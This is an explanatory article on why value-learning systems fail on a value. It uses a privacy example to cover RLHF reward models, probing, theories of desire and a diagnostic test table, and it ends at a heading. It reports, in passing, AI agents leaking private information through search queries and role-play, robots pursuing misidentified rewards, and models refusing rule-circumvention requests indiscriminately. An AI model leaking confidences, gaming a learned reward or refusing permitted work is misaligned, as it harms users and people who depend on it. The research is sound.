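# Value learning failures in AI systems: missing values versus representational limits

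## What it means for a system to represent a value and to have it

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to build systems that learn human values from data about people, such as their choices between two answers or records of what they do, and then act on those values. Systems trained this way sometimes fail repeatedly on one particular value. For example, an otherwise accurate and helpful assistant may keep passing on things that people told it in confidence. One explanation is that the assistant lacks the value, although nothing in its design stopped it from learning it. Another is that its design prevents it from representing the value, in which case more data of the same kind will never help. These problems need different fixes, and telling them apart requires a precise account of what it means for a system to represent a value and what more it takes to have one.

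### How systems learn values from people

The usual method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with comparisons: people read two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then take a pretrained language model, remove the last layer, which predicts words, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. This is the reward model, and its number is meant to track how good people would find the reply. To connect numbers to choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

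$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose Alex has told a friend about an eating disorder and asked the friend to keep it quiet, and a colleague now asks what is wrong with Alex. Reply A deflects the question and gets a reward of 2.0. Reply B tells the colleague everything and gets 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 82% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to assign higher probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the human choice. Here it is about 0.20 if the annotator picked A and about 1.70 if the annotator picked B. Adding 100 to both rewards would change neither the prediction nor the penalty, since both depend only on the difference between the rewards.

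The size of the gap doesn't indicate its cause, though. A difference of 1.5 might come from A's discretion, its warmer tone, or its length.

In the last step, developers train the policy, the model that writes the replies, to earn a high reward. They usually subtract a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. This step does not reinforce a value that has no effect on the reward, and may erode it. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studied research agents that read a company's private files and search the open web. An agent trained only for task success leaked more private information through its search queries than it had before that training.

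Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed in 2000, works from behaviour instead of comparisons. The algorithm observes what someone does and looks for a reward function under which those actions make sense. Many functions usually fit. A nurse who closes the door before discussing a patient may care about the patient's privacy or may just want quiet. A function that assigns zero reward to everything fits any behaviour.

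Both methods treat a human preference as something that takes in a situation and puts out a choice. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objected that such a black box gives no guidance once the world changes. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above the land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress and the Supreme Court had to decide what the old rule had been for, and they could not have learned that from a record of past choices. Sotala proposes instead that each human value is a mental concept that groups together situations that have been rewarding and carries a positive or negative feeling. Sotala presents this conjecture about people as preliminary, but it raises the question, for machines as much as for people, of whether a value consists in a pattern of choices or in something inside that produces them.

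### Three questions about one value

Privacy is a good test case because the same words can be acceptable in one setting and violate privacy in another. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its setting, which cover who is sending what to whom, about whom, and on what terms. A doctor may discuss Alex's depression with a consulting specialist but not with friends at a dinner party.

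**Does the system encode information about the value?** In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) wrote 500 pairs of scenarios much like the doctor's and recorded the internal activity of four language models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, as they processed the scenarios. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off that activity, to separate acceptable information flows from unacceptable ones. The best probe for each model did this perfectly on these scenarios. Scenarios built from templates are easy to separate, since a word like "party" may reveal the answer, but a probe trained only on the templates also worked on an existing privacy benchmark, ConfAIde, where it scored 0.84 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

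Whether a model appears to represent a value depends on the probe used to look for it. When Wang and colleagues used only the direction in which activity varied most between paired scenarios, they scored 0.43 on the same benchmark, no better than chance. With three directions, they scored 0.77. *Conditional probing* (2021) includes this dependence in its definitions. The researcher first chooses a family of probes, then measures how well the best probe in that family recovers the property. Saying that a model does not encode privacy therefore means that no probe of the chosen kind, trained on the data used, could find it.

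**Does the information affect scores or choices?** For a reward model, one can test this by keeping the reply fixed, changing only the recipient from Alex's doctor to a nosy colleague, and checking whether the reward falls. For a policy, the test is its behavior. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B play a character who knows a friend's secret and is casually asked about it over lunch. It leaked in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios, though sharing was fine in half of the 200. On 270 harder scenarios from ConfAIde, the four models tested leaked between 24% and 39% of the time.

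Wang and colleagues call this a gap between awareness and behaviour. That may be right, but they read the probe at the end of a prompt that asked whether a practice was acceptable "from a privacy standpoint", and measured the leaks while the model was chatting in character. The information the probe found may be weaker, or absent, when nothing in the prompt raises privacy.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for a pattern of activity to represent a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a given task, and the pattern can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. To test for use, researchers erase the information, leave the rest of the activity unchanged, and check whether performance on the task suffers. Because use is relative to a task, a model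 could represent privacy when judging but not when chatting. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this ties representation too closely to single tasks, because a real representation ought to explain behaviour across many. The objection has force against Harding's account as a general theory of representation, but keeping the task in view is safer when diagnosing a fault, because the fault appeared in a particular task.

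Harding's third mark also matters for explaining failures. If a language model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, it may have misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. Similarly, a model that wrongly represented the colleague as someone Alex had already told would leak the diagnosis even if it gave privacy full weight, so a leak alone does not show that the model gives privacy no weight.

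The MosaicLeaks study illustrates the question of whether an objective's form allows it to express a value at all. An agent working for a fictional retailer, Lee's Market, searches the web twice for the company's traffic growth in 2020. Its third query is about something else but contains the figure 15%. Each query looks harmless on its own, but someone who sees all three can infer the private fact that Lee's online traffic grew 15% that year.

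Now suppose the objective scores each query separately and adds up the scores. Let A be the growth searches and B the later query. Either alone should get no penalty, but the two together should get a penalty of 1. If A and B each get 0, the sum is 0 and the objective doesn't penalize the leak. If each gets one half, the sum is correct, but the objective also penalizes harmless searches. No assignment of penalties works, so collecting more examples would not help. An objective that scores the whole sequence of queries can penalize only the combination, even if it still outputs a single number.

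Gurung and colleagues trained with a penalty that covers both single queries and their accumulation. Leakage in a four-billion-parameter model fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, while accuracy on the research questions rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. Because they changed more than the form of the penalty, these figures show that the combined changes work. The conclusion that scoring queries separately cannot work comes from the arithmetic.

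### Wanting something, in people and in machines

Suppose a probe finds that a model represents privacy, but the model leaks private information anyway. Does the model value privacy? Philosophers have long had a similar disagreement about what it takes for a person to desire something.

The most widely held view ties desire to action. In the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The disposition need not always lead to action, so Janet may crave a mango even when she has none and is unwilling to go to the shop. A well-known problem for this view is that people can seem to act on a desire they don't have. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault may serve that way even though she does not want to double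 fault. Similarly, a model that refuses every question about any named person would protect a person's secret, but its indiscriminate refusals are poor evidence that it cares about privacy.

On the dispositional view, a model that encodes a privacy norm does not have it as a value if the norm would never alter the model's choices under any circumstances. This is hard to establish because the norm may affect choices only in some situations. A model that reveals secrets in casual conversation but keeps them when the prompt mentions confidentiality does have a disposition to protect secrets, with a narrow trigger. Investigators who apply this view therefore need to test the model in varied situations.

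*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a rival, representational view, on which to desire something is to hold an internal representation with that content and the appropriate causal powers. The paper applies this view to the characters of Smallville, a simulated town in which each character is a program with a language model at its core and a memory written in plain English. One character's memory included a sentence giving the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party. The program passed that sentence to the planning step, and the character went round inviting every resident. If the same sentence were in a file that the planning step never opened, it would keep its meaning but lose its causal powers, so the representational view would not count it as a desire either.

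The two views agree that a model does not have a value merely because it contains information that has no effect on its choices. They differ over a value that is connected to the model's choices but is always outweighed by a stronger one, such as helpfulness. A representationalist can point to the internal state and call it a weak desire. A dispositionalist has to find a situation, perhaps an artificial one, where the stronger value no longer applies and the behaviour changes. In practice, most investigators will want both kinds of evidence.

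Even a representation that causally affects a system's behavior may not show that the system has the corresponding value. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that finding an active concept in a network does not establish which proposition it belongs to, or what attitude the system takes to that proposition. Activity for "secret" might reflect a belief that Alex's illness is a secret, a goal of keeping it secret, or a goal of exposing it. Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would hold in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would hold in its weights. Because probes read activations, they could miss a standing concern for privacy that a given prompt doesn't activate.

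A less popular theory of desire, Timothy Schroeder's, is hard to apply to RLHF. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it as the claim that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. In RLHF, the representations that drive learning are largely in the reward model. On Schroeder's theory, the value therefore seems to belong to the training process, and it is unclear what the finished policy has once learning stops.

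In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher who runs a research group on the moral abilities of language models, draws a distinction that is easier to test. He defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and divides it in two. Analytical competence is recognising and understanding the reasons, and so knowing which actions they support. Practical competence is being disposed to take those actions. A person can have either without the other. Someone may see what is right and be disinclined to do it, while someone who is hopeless at moral argument may still be reliably kind.

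Lazar's group has mostly studied the analytical side. In written cases, the models it tested identified the morally relevant features better than people did, including philosophers. But when the group asked OpenAI's GPT models for help getting around a rule, they refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved to be followed. Lazar attributes this to the later stages of training rather than a lack of ability.

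Analytical competence requires a model to use information about a value as well as encode it. A model that correctly explains why Alex's friend should keep quiet is using information about privacy to produce its answer, so the information passes Harding's test for that task. But the model may not use that information when the colleague asks over lunch. An evaluation made up of questions about privacy will not detect this failure, because the model will answer them correctly.

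### Missing values and representational limits

A value is missing from a system when the system could represent it but did not learn it, or gives it no weight in its scores or choices. A representational limit exists when the system's features, or the form of its objective, cannot express the value however much data the system gets. The three questions help distinguish these cases but don't always settle which one applies. If the form of the objective cannot express the value, that is a limit. If it can, and the information is present but unused, the value is missing. When no probe finds the information, either diagnosis is possible, because the training data may never have given the system a reason to learn it, or the inputs may never have contained it. Several causes can produce the same leak, including gaps in the data and people who had no settled preference.

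A system can also lose a value it once had. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on benign data can break contextual privacy in language models. One of its tests gives a model access to material such as calendars and emails, asks it to carry out a final action such as sending a message, and counts how often it withholds or redacts what the recipient should not see. This fine-tuning does not change the model's architecture, so a drop in that count is not evidence of a representational limit. The count also does not show whether the training erased the model's information about privacy or only stopped the model from acting on it.

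A claim that a system "cannot" represent a value is always relative to stated inputs, architecture and training method. A reward model that sees only the sentence "Alex has depression" must give it the same score whether a specialist or a dinner guest will read it. Adding the recipient to the input removes that limit. If developers train only the final layer of a reward model, and the frozen layers beneath it do not distinguish one recipient from another, no number of comparisons will teach the model the difference, but unfreezing those layers might.

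Limits on what training can achieve are the easiest to overstate. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports an experiment in which facts about a user accumulate over a series of tasks. A fact that is appropriate to disclose in one task may be inappropriate in another, so the model cannot rely on a fixed list of facts to suppress. After 48 tasks, an untreated four-billion-parameter model had wrongly disclosed about 26% of the facts at some point. An existing reinforcement learning method reduced this only to about 21%, but the paper's proposed method kept it below 5%, starting from the same model. This success shows that a model of that size can learn to keep track of who should learn what, despite the first method's poor result. A training failure is evidence of a limit only for the inputs, architecture and training that have been tried.

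## How different causes produce the same failure

A reward model may keep scoring a reply that reveals Alex's diagnosis above one that protects it, for any of five reasons. The first is a data gap, where annotators rarely compared replies that differed in discretion, so training never taught the model to penalize leaks. The second is an unused representation, where the model registers the leak internally but its score ignores it. Both are cases of a missing value, because the same system could have had the value. The third is a missing feature, where the inputs, or the internal features computed from them, are the same whether or not a reply betrays a secret. The fourth is a form limit, where the model has every feature it needs, but no objective of the chosen mathematical form ranks replies as people do. Missing features and form limits are both representational limits. The fifth is the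 lack of a settled value, where the annotators had no stable preference about secrets. This is neither a missing value nor a representational limit, since even a perfect learner would have nothing to find.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the problems of RLHF differently. They call a problem fundamental if overcoming it would take a method other than RLHF, and they include human judgements that depend on context absent from the training examples. That may be right for human values as a whole, but it is often too pessimistic for a single value, because a developer who adds missing context such as the recipient to the input is still using RLHF.

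### The privacy example in numbers

Suppose people judge replies by their utility, which equals helpfulness plus twice privacy, where privacy is 1 if the reply keeps the secret and 0 if it leaks it. Reply A leaks the secret and has helpfulness 3, while reply B keeps it and has helpfulness 2.

$$U_A = 3 + 2 \times 0 = 3, \qquad U_B = 2 + 2 \times 1 = 4$$

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference of 1 into the chance that people choose B:

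$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} = 0.73$$

A reward model with the right weight on helpfulness and no weight on privacy scores A at 3 and B at 2. The difference has the same size but the opposite sign, so the model's predicted probability that B is preferred is $1/(1+e^{1}) = 0.27$.

Training on pairs like this one would not necessarily correct the model. Write $w_H$ and $w_P$ for its weights on helpfulness and privacy. Its score difference in favour of B is

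$$r_B - r_A = w_H(2-3) + w_P(1-0) = w_P - w_H,$$

and people's choices require this to equal 1. The true weights, 1 and 2, satisfy that. So do a weight of −1 on helpfulness and 0 on privacy. A model with no notion of privacy could match the 73% exactly by learning that people dislike helpful answers.

We now add an equal number of pairs in which A keeps the secret and B leaks it. We call these agreement pairs, because helpfulness and privacy favour the same reply, and we call the original ones conflict pairs. In an agreement pair, A has utility 5 and B has utility 2, so people choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-3}) = 0.95$. To match this probability, the weights must satisfy $w_H + w_P = 3$. Only the true weights satisfy both this equation and $w_P - w_H = 1$.

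The two kinds of pair also separate a model that has a privacy feature from one that lacks it. A model cannot do better, on average, than to predict the true probability $p$ of each choice, and its penalty is then $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. With a privacy feature, the lowest possible penalties are

$$\text{conflict: } 0.731 \times 0.313 + 0.269 \times 1.313 = 0.582$$

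$$\text{agreement: } 0.9526 \times 0.0486 + 0.0474 \times 3.0486 = 0.191$$

and their average is about 0.39. Without a privacy feature the two kinds of pair are indistinguishable, because each offers a reply with helpfulness 3 and a reply with helpfulness 2. The model has to give one probability for both. The best choice is the average rate at which people pick A, $(0.269 + 0.953)/2 = 0.611$, and the penalty is

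$$-0.611\ln 0.611 - 0.389\ln 0.389 = 0.67.$$

Giving each option a 50% probability would produce a loss of 0.69. A million more comparisons would make the estimate of 0.611 more precise but wouldn't change the loss. The model would still put a weight of 0.45 on helpfulness, less than half the true weight, so a missing feature can distort what a model learns about the values it does represent.

People's choices look like noise to a model that lacks the privacy feature. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the general effect with two classes that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. *JUCAL* (2026) states the common rule of thumb that more samples reduce a model's ignorance, while more features per sample reduce the apparent noise. For data gaps, the rule must also account for where the samples come from. *Epistemic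 Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes ignorance that no amount of data from the usual source removes, though one sample from elsewhere would. Likewise, no number of conflict pairs determines $w_H$, but agreement pairs do.

### One wrong prediction, several explanations

An investigator who knows only that the model put the chance of B at 0.27, when people chose it 73% of the time, can't tell which of three causes is responsible. The first is that no training pair differed in privacy. The term containing $w_P$ was then zero in every comparison, so any value of $w_P$ fitted equally well, and training would leave the weight near its starting value, typically close to zero. The second is an unused representation, where the model computes whether a reply leaks private information but the score doesn't depend on the result. The third is a missing feature, which leaves $w_P$ with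 nothing to multiply.

A reward model can have all the relevant facts and still fail because its form limits how it can combine them. Suppose Alex has sometimes agreed to let the friend tell people. In those cases telling people doesn't violate Alex's privacy, and people prefer the more helpful reply 73% of the time. The reward model knows whether each reply discloses the illness and whether Alex consented, but it can only add a separate score for each fact. Consent is a fact about the situation, so both replies get the same score for it, and it cancels when the model compares them. The model must therefore treat disclosure the same with and without consent. If Alex had consented in nine of every ten training pairs, the model's best prediction would be a 0.32 probability that people prefer the discreet reply in every pair, including those where Alex had not consented. Adding more pairs in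 the same proportions would not change this, but adding a term for disclosure without consent would. Even a reward model that can combine its features in any way cannot represent preference cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Lastly, annotators who had never thought about discretion might have preferred the more helpful reply and picked B only 27% of the time, then picked B 73% of the time after someone explained how the leak would affect Alex. In that case, the model would have reproduced its training data accurately and still failed the later check.

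Experiments show the same convergence. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) wrote the true reward for simulated robots and generated comparisons from it. They trained a reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward. For a robot that feeds a patient, the reward model picked the better of two new runs 97.6% of the time, but the robot trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. The cause was a gap in the data. Most of the example runs had brought the spoon in from the front, so the model learned to reward moving the spoon backwards, and the robot carried it past the patient's head. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates a simpler gap with the video game CoinRun,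 where the coin is always on the right, so "get the coin" and "run right" fit training equally well.

When Tien and colleagues hid the food particles from the feeding robot's reward model, the robot succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the model had all the relevant features. It brought the spoon to the mouth but did not keep the food on it. A robot that also couldn't observe the food particles but was trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, so the failure came from learning the reward. Random errors in the preference labels also made the robots' performance fall sharply, even though test accuracy stayed high.

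Their itch-scratching task is harder to classify. The robot still could not scratch when the researchers used more comparisons, a larger network, perfect labels and inputs containing every necessary measurement. Performance rose sharply once they added an input indicating whether the robot had just completed a scratch. This counts as a missing feature because the network never computed it, although in principle it could have. An investigator who checked only the list of inputs would have wrongly ruled out a missing feature.

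A gap in the data need not cause a failure. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people know a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if they have never seen that stranger near one, because they infer it from other things the stranger values, such as health. A system that could make such inferences might work out how harmful a leak would be from what it had learned about trust or embarrassment. A gap in the data is therefore evidence that missing data caused the failure, but the investigator still has to show that filling the gap removes the failure.

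### When the annotators had nothing settled to teach

The figure of 73% could itself mean several things. Every annotator might lean towards B and waver. Or 73% of them might always choose B and the rest always A. Or 46% might always choose B while the other 54% have no preference and toss a coin, which adds another 27%. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish such cases, however many there are. Two additions can: put the same question to the same person twice, and allow "no preference" as an answer. Their formulas give these results for the conflict pair:

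| What lies behind the 73% | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | "No preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans to B and wavers | 39% | 39% | 0% |
| A fixed split between B and A | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Some always choose B, the rest toss a coin | 39% | 27% | 54% |

People who choose between replies at random have no settled value. In a fixed split, people know what they want but disagree with each other, which needs a different remedy. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data and assumed that people without a preference choose either reply with equal probability. Real annotators without a preference may tend to pick the longer reply, or the one on the left.

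In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two patients should get a kidney and repeated six of the questions within and across sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to the least stable participants made more errors, which an investigator could easily blame on the model. But some participants' rules became simpler over the sessions, so a changed answer does not always mean there was no value to learn.

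Unstable answers can also alter what a model learns. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They warn that repeating questions can miss misunderstandings, because someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will consistently answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask.

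### Why watching behaviour is not enough

Many different wants can explain one action, as with the nurse who closes the door. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that even extensive observation, combined with a preference for simple explanations, is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all its biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. The paper's first theorem, which is almost trivial, is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose Alex's friend always deflects questions about Alex's illness.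 The friend may value Alex's privacy and act sensibly on it, want nothing and follow a fixed rule, or want only to perform the actions observed. The friend may even want the secret to get out and always choose the action that serves that aim worst. All four accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation cannot separate them.

Choosing the simplest account of the behaviour does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates its planner and reward. Any such program can also generate the behaviour, and a few more lines turn the behaviour into an empty account, such as "wants nothing, follows this rule". The program for an empty account is therefore never much longer than the shortest program for any account. The opposite of the sensible account is also only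 slightly longer to program, since it just adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner.

They also argue that the sensible account is much longer than the empty ones, since it must specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers sway people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. This is the weaker part of the case, and they present it as a conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might generate it from the person's actual wants and biases. The result about opposites does not depend on the conjecture. At best, "values privacy" is shorter than "wants leaks and always fails" by two minus signs, which is very little basis for a diagnosis.

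An assumption about how people make mistakes does help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is still learning to act well. If an observer knows only that the agent's average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero, the observer can in general infer only which action the agent prefers in each state. If the observer can assume that the agent picks better actions with exponentially higher probability, there are guarantees on how closely the whole reward function can be recovered. The Bradley-Terry model relies on an assumption of this second type, and it works if annotators' errors are random in the way assumed. If annotators skim and regularly overlook leaks, the oversight will appear in a Bradley-Terry fit as indifference to privacy.

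It is unclear how many such assumptions an algorithm needs. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences let the algorithm interpret everything people have written about psychology. In its pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate them.

The same problem arises when the agent is an AI system. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments work in its training population. They construct two internal models of the world that fit everything observed there but differ for patients whose blood pressure another drug has altered. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%. Under the other, the rates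 are 80% and 40%. An observer therefore cannot tell which treatment the system would choose for them. Bellot et al. also prove that behaviour alone does not reveal whether a system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

Diagnosing a reward model is easier for its developer than for an observer, because the developer can read the training data, question the annotators again, change the inputs or the form of the objective, and retrain. Each of these steps is more relevant to some of the five causes than to others.

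### Which tests to run, and in what order

The investigator should first confirm that the failure is stable, since a single bad reply needs no deep explanation. The next step is to return to the annotators and estimate from repeated answers how predictable their choices are. The floor of 0.39 is known here only because the example began with a formula for utility, and with real people later loss figures are hard to interpret without such an estimate. The investigator should then count the relevant training pairs, which takes little work. Retraining with new pairs, new inputs or a new form takes more. After each retraining, the investigator should measure loss on equal numbers of fresh conflict and agreement pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Bradley-Terry data identify reward differences only for the kinds of comparison they cover, so a low loss on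 the old data is weak evidence about other kinds.

Probes and steering come last, partly because their results are easy to overinterpret. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), a model's statements about which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes better than any probe did, so a probe's poor performance does not show that the model lacks the feature. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining reward models, found that in two such models a component's apparent contribution to the score did not predict its causal importance.

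Causes can also combine. A base model may have learned about secrets in pretraining, but if the comparisons never varied in privacy, they did not train the scoring layer to use that knowledge. This combines a data gap with an unused representation. A data gap combined with a missing feature is harder to diagnose. Adding new pairs alone leaves the loss at 0.67, because the model cannot tell the paired responses apart, and adding a new input alone does nothing, because no pair trains its weight. An investigator who undid each change before trying the next would wrongly rule out both causes. Each change should therefore stay in place for later tests, as the table assumes, although its entries describe each cause acting alone.

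| Test, in order | Data gap | Unused representation | Missing feature | Form limit | No settled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the failure in new wordings, then ask for the value outright | Stable; value may appear when asked for | Stable; value appears when asked for | Stable; value does not appear | Stable; value may appear in words but not in scores | May shift with the wording |
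| 2. Ask the same people again, allowing "no preference" | Mostly the same answers | Mostly the same answers | Mostly the same answers | Mostly the same answers | Answers change, or people abstain |
| 3. Count training pairs in which privacy varies independently of helpfulness | Few or none | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number, with inconsistent labels |
| 4. Add such pairs and retrain | Loss falls to about 0.39 | Loss falls, usually after few pairs | Loss stays at about 0.67 | Loss stays above the floor | Loss stays high |
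| 5. Add the missing fact to the input | No further change | No further change | Loss falls to about 0.39 | No further change | No further change |
| 6. Change the form of the objective | No further change | No further change | No further change | Loss falls to the floor | No further change |
| 7. Probe the original model for the value, then steer | Probe may succeed or fail | Probe succeeds; steering may change the choice | Probe fails | Probe may find the separate features | Result says little about the cause |

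## Testing whether the failure is stable and whether the value appears when asked for

If an investigator sees the assistant tell the colleague about Alex's illness, they should check three things before looking for a cause: how often the leak happens, whether the wording of the test produced it, and whether the same model recognises that the illness is a secret when a prompt asks about it. These checks involve prompting the model and counting its responses, without retraining it. They are easy to skip, but at least one prominent report of weak moral reasoning in language models looked much less alarming after other researchers questioned the same kinds of model differently.

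### Faults of measurement

A language model normally picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so each reply is one random draw. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* that if a model gives an answer a 10% probability, five draws at a common setting, which makes likely words even more likely, will miss that answer 81% of the time. Without that setting, the chance of missing it is $0.9^5$, or 59%, and it would take 29 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Five discreet replies are therefore too few to show that a model reliably keeps secrets, and a single leak may come from a model that nearly always keeps them.

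Sampling more answers will not help if the answer depends on the question's format. Shen and colleagues asked open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters 206 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. They varied details that should not affect the answer. One prompt started the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and another opened with a trivial example question about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the letters attached to the options or replaced them with numbers. They measured the answers in three ways: by the probability of the option's letter, by the probability of the whole written answer, and by sampling generated text.

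The models' preferred answers shifted under all three methods. Scoring the whole written answer was the most stable method on average, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. Perhaps the most useful result for an investigator is that some models, such as Bloomz, put more probability on the letter "A" with a space before it than on "A" alone. Looking up the wrong one could change the preferred answer on more than half of the questions, so an investigator might conclude that such a model lacks a value because of an error in one line of code.

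Format also affects much larger models. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. It reversed the order of the options and had the models reply with either a number or the full text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two teams using different formats could easily have disagreed about which country a model resembled.

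Khan and colleagues also revisited a study in which models had to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. The study's main findings did not replicate when models could answer that they were indifferent. Forcing a choice hides a model's indifference, as it does with annotators who have no preference and pick at random.

Stability alone is not enough. Shen and colleagues point out that a method that always gave every option equal probability would be perfectly stable but uninformative. A measured value should change when relevant details change, but not when irrelevant ones do. Lazar describes a test of whether models' preferences respond to relevant details. His group wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement in which one morally important quantity gradually increases, and had models choose between each version and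 30 unrelated statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose the statement more often as the quantity increases. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for one base model.

The same design suits the privacy case. The investigator could keep the lunch conversation fixed and make the secret more serious, from a disliked nickname to a bad exam result to the eating disorder. If the model leaks less often as the secret gets more serious, this suggests that sensitivity affects its choice but carries too little weight. A flat leak rate is more worrying, although something else in the conversation, such as a strong push to be chatty, could still be masking the effect.

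### When the benchmark is too strict

A stable low score can still mislead if the scoring is wrong. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for judging how well a model reasons about them. Fifty-three moral philosophy experts wrote the criteria and weighted each from −3, for a serious fault, to +3, for something essential. A language model judges which criteria each response meets. A response scores 100 if it meets every desirable criterion and commits none of the faults. The best models scored roughly 60 to 70, which looked poor for systems that write fluent ethical advice.

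Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, objected that the philosophers and the models had done different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis might contain, while the models wrote an essay, and a sensible essay leaves some of those things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' task, writing a list of criteria, and had the benchmark's judge check how much of the human list each model's list covered. On 100 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.9 for its essays and 89.0 for its lists, GPT-5.4 scored 68.2 and 88.0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.9 and 83.6.

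A second result in the same paper has nearly identical numbers and is easy to confuse with this one. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check the human criteria against MoReBench's rule that a criterion should not be tied to one line of argument. It flagged many for combining several demands or requiring a particular way of making a point. After a review by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 44% of the criteria had new wording. The models' original essays, unchanged, then scored an average of 89.3 instead of 70.9.

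The first result is good evidence that the essays understated what the models could identify, so a consideration's absence from an open-ended answer does not show that the model has no grasp of it. But the list-writing test barely separates strong models from weak ones. Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters, scored 81.2, less than eight points below Claude Opus 4.6. Either listing moral considerations is easy, or long lists catch most human criteria regardless of the lists' quality. The second explanation deserves some weight because, in the 100 cases that Zhu and Lazar examined for unshared points, the models' lists had more than twice as many of these points as the philosophers' lists did.

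The rewriting result proves less than its size suggests. More general criteria are easier for anyone to meet, so scores were almost certain to rise. Whether the rise corrected an error or lowered the standard depends on whether the original criteria were flawed. Zhu and Lazar make a fair case that the originals broke the benchmark's own rules. They also say that we can't tell whether 60% is good or bad without a human score on the essay task, but *MoReBench* reports something close to one. Experts wrote analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas, aiming for high quality, and the judge gave two sets of these analyses average scores of 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The comparison is rough because benchmarks of this type tend to favour longer answers, but it makes a score of 70 look less like a failure.

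### Right answers for the wrong reasons

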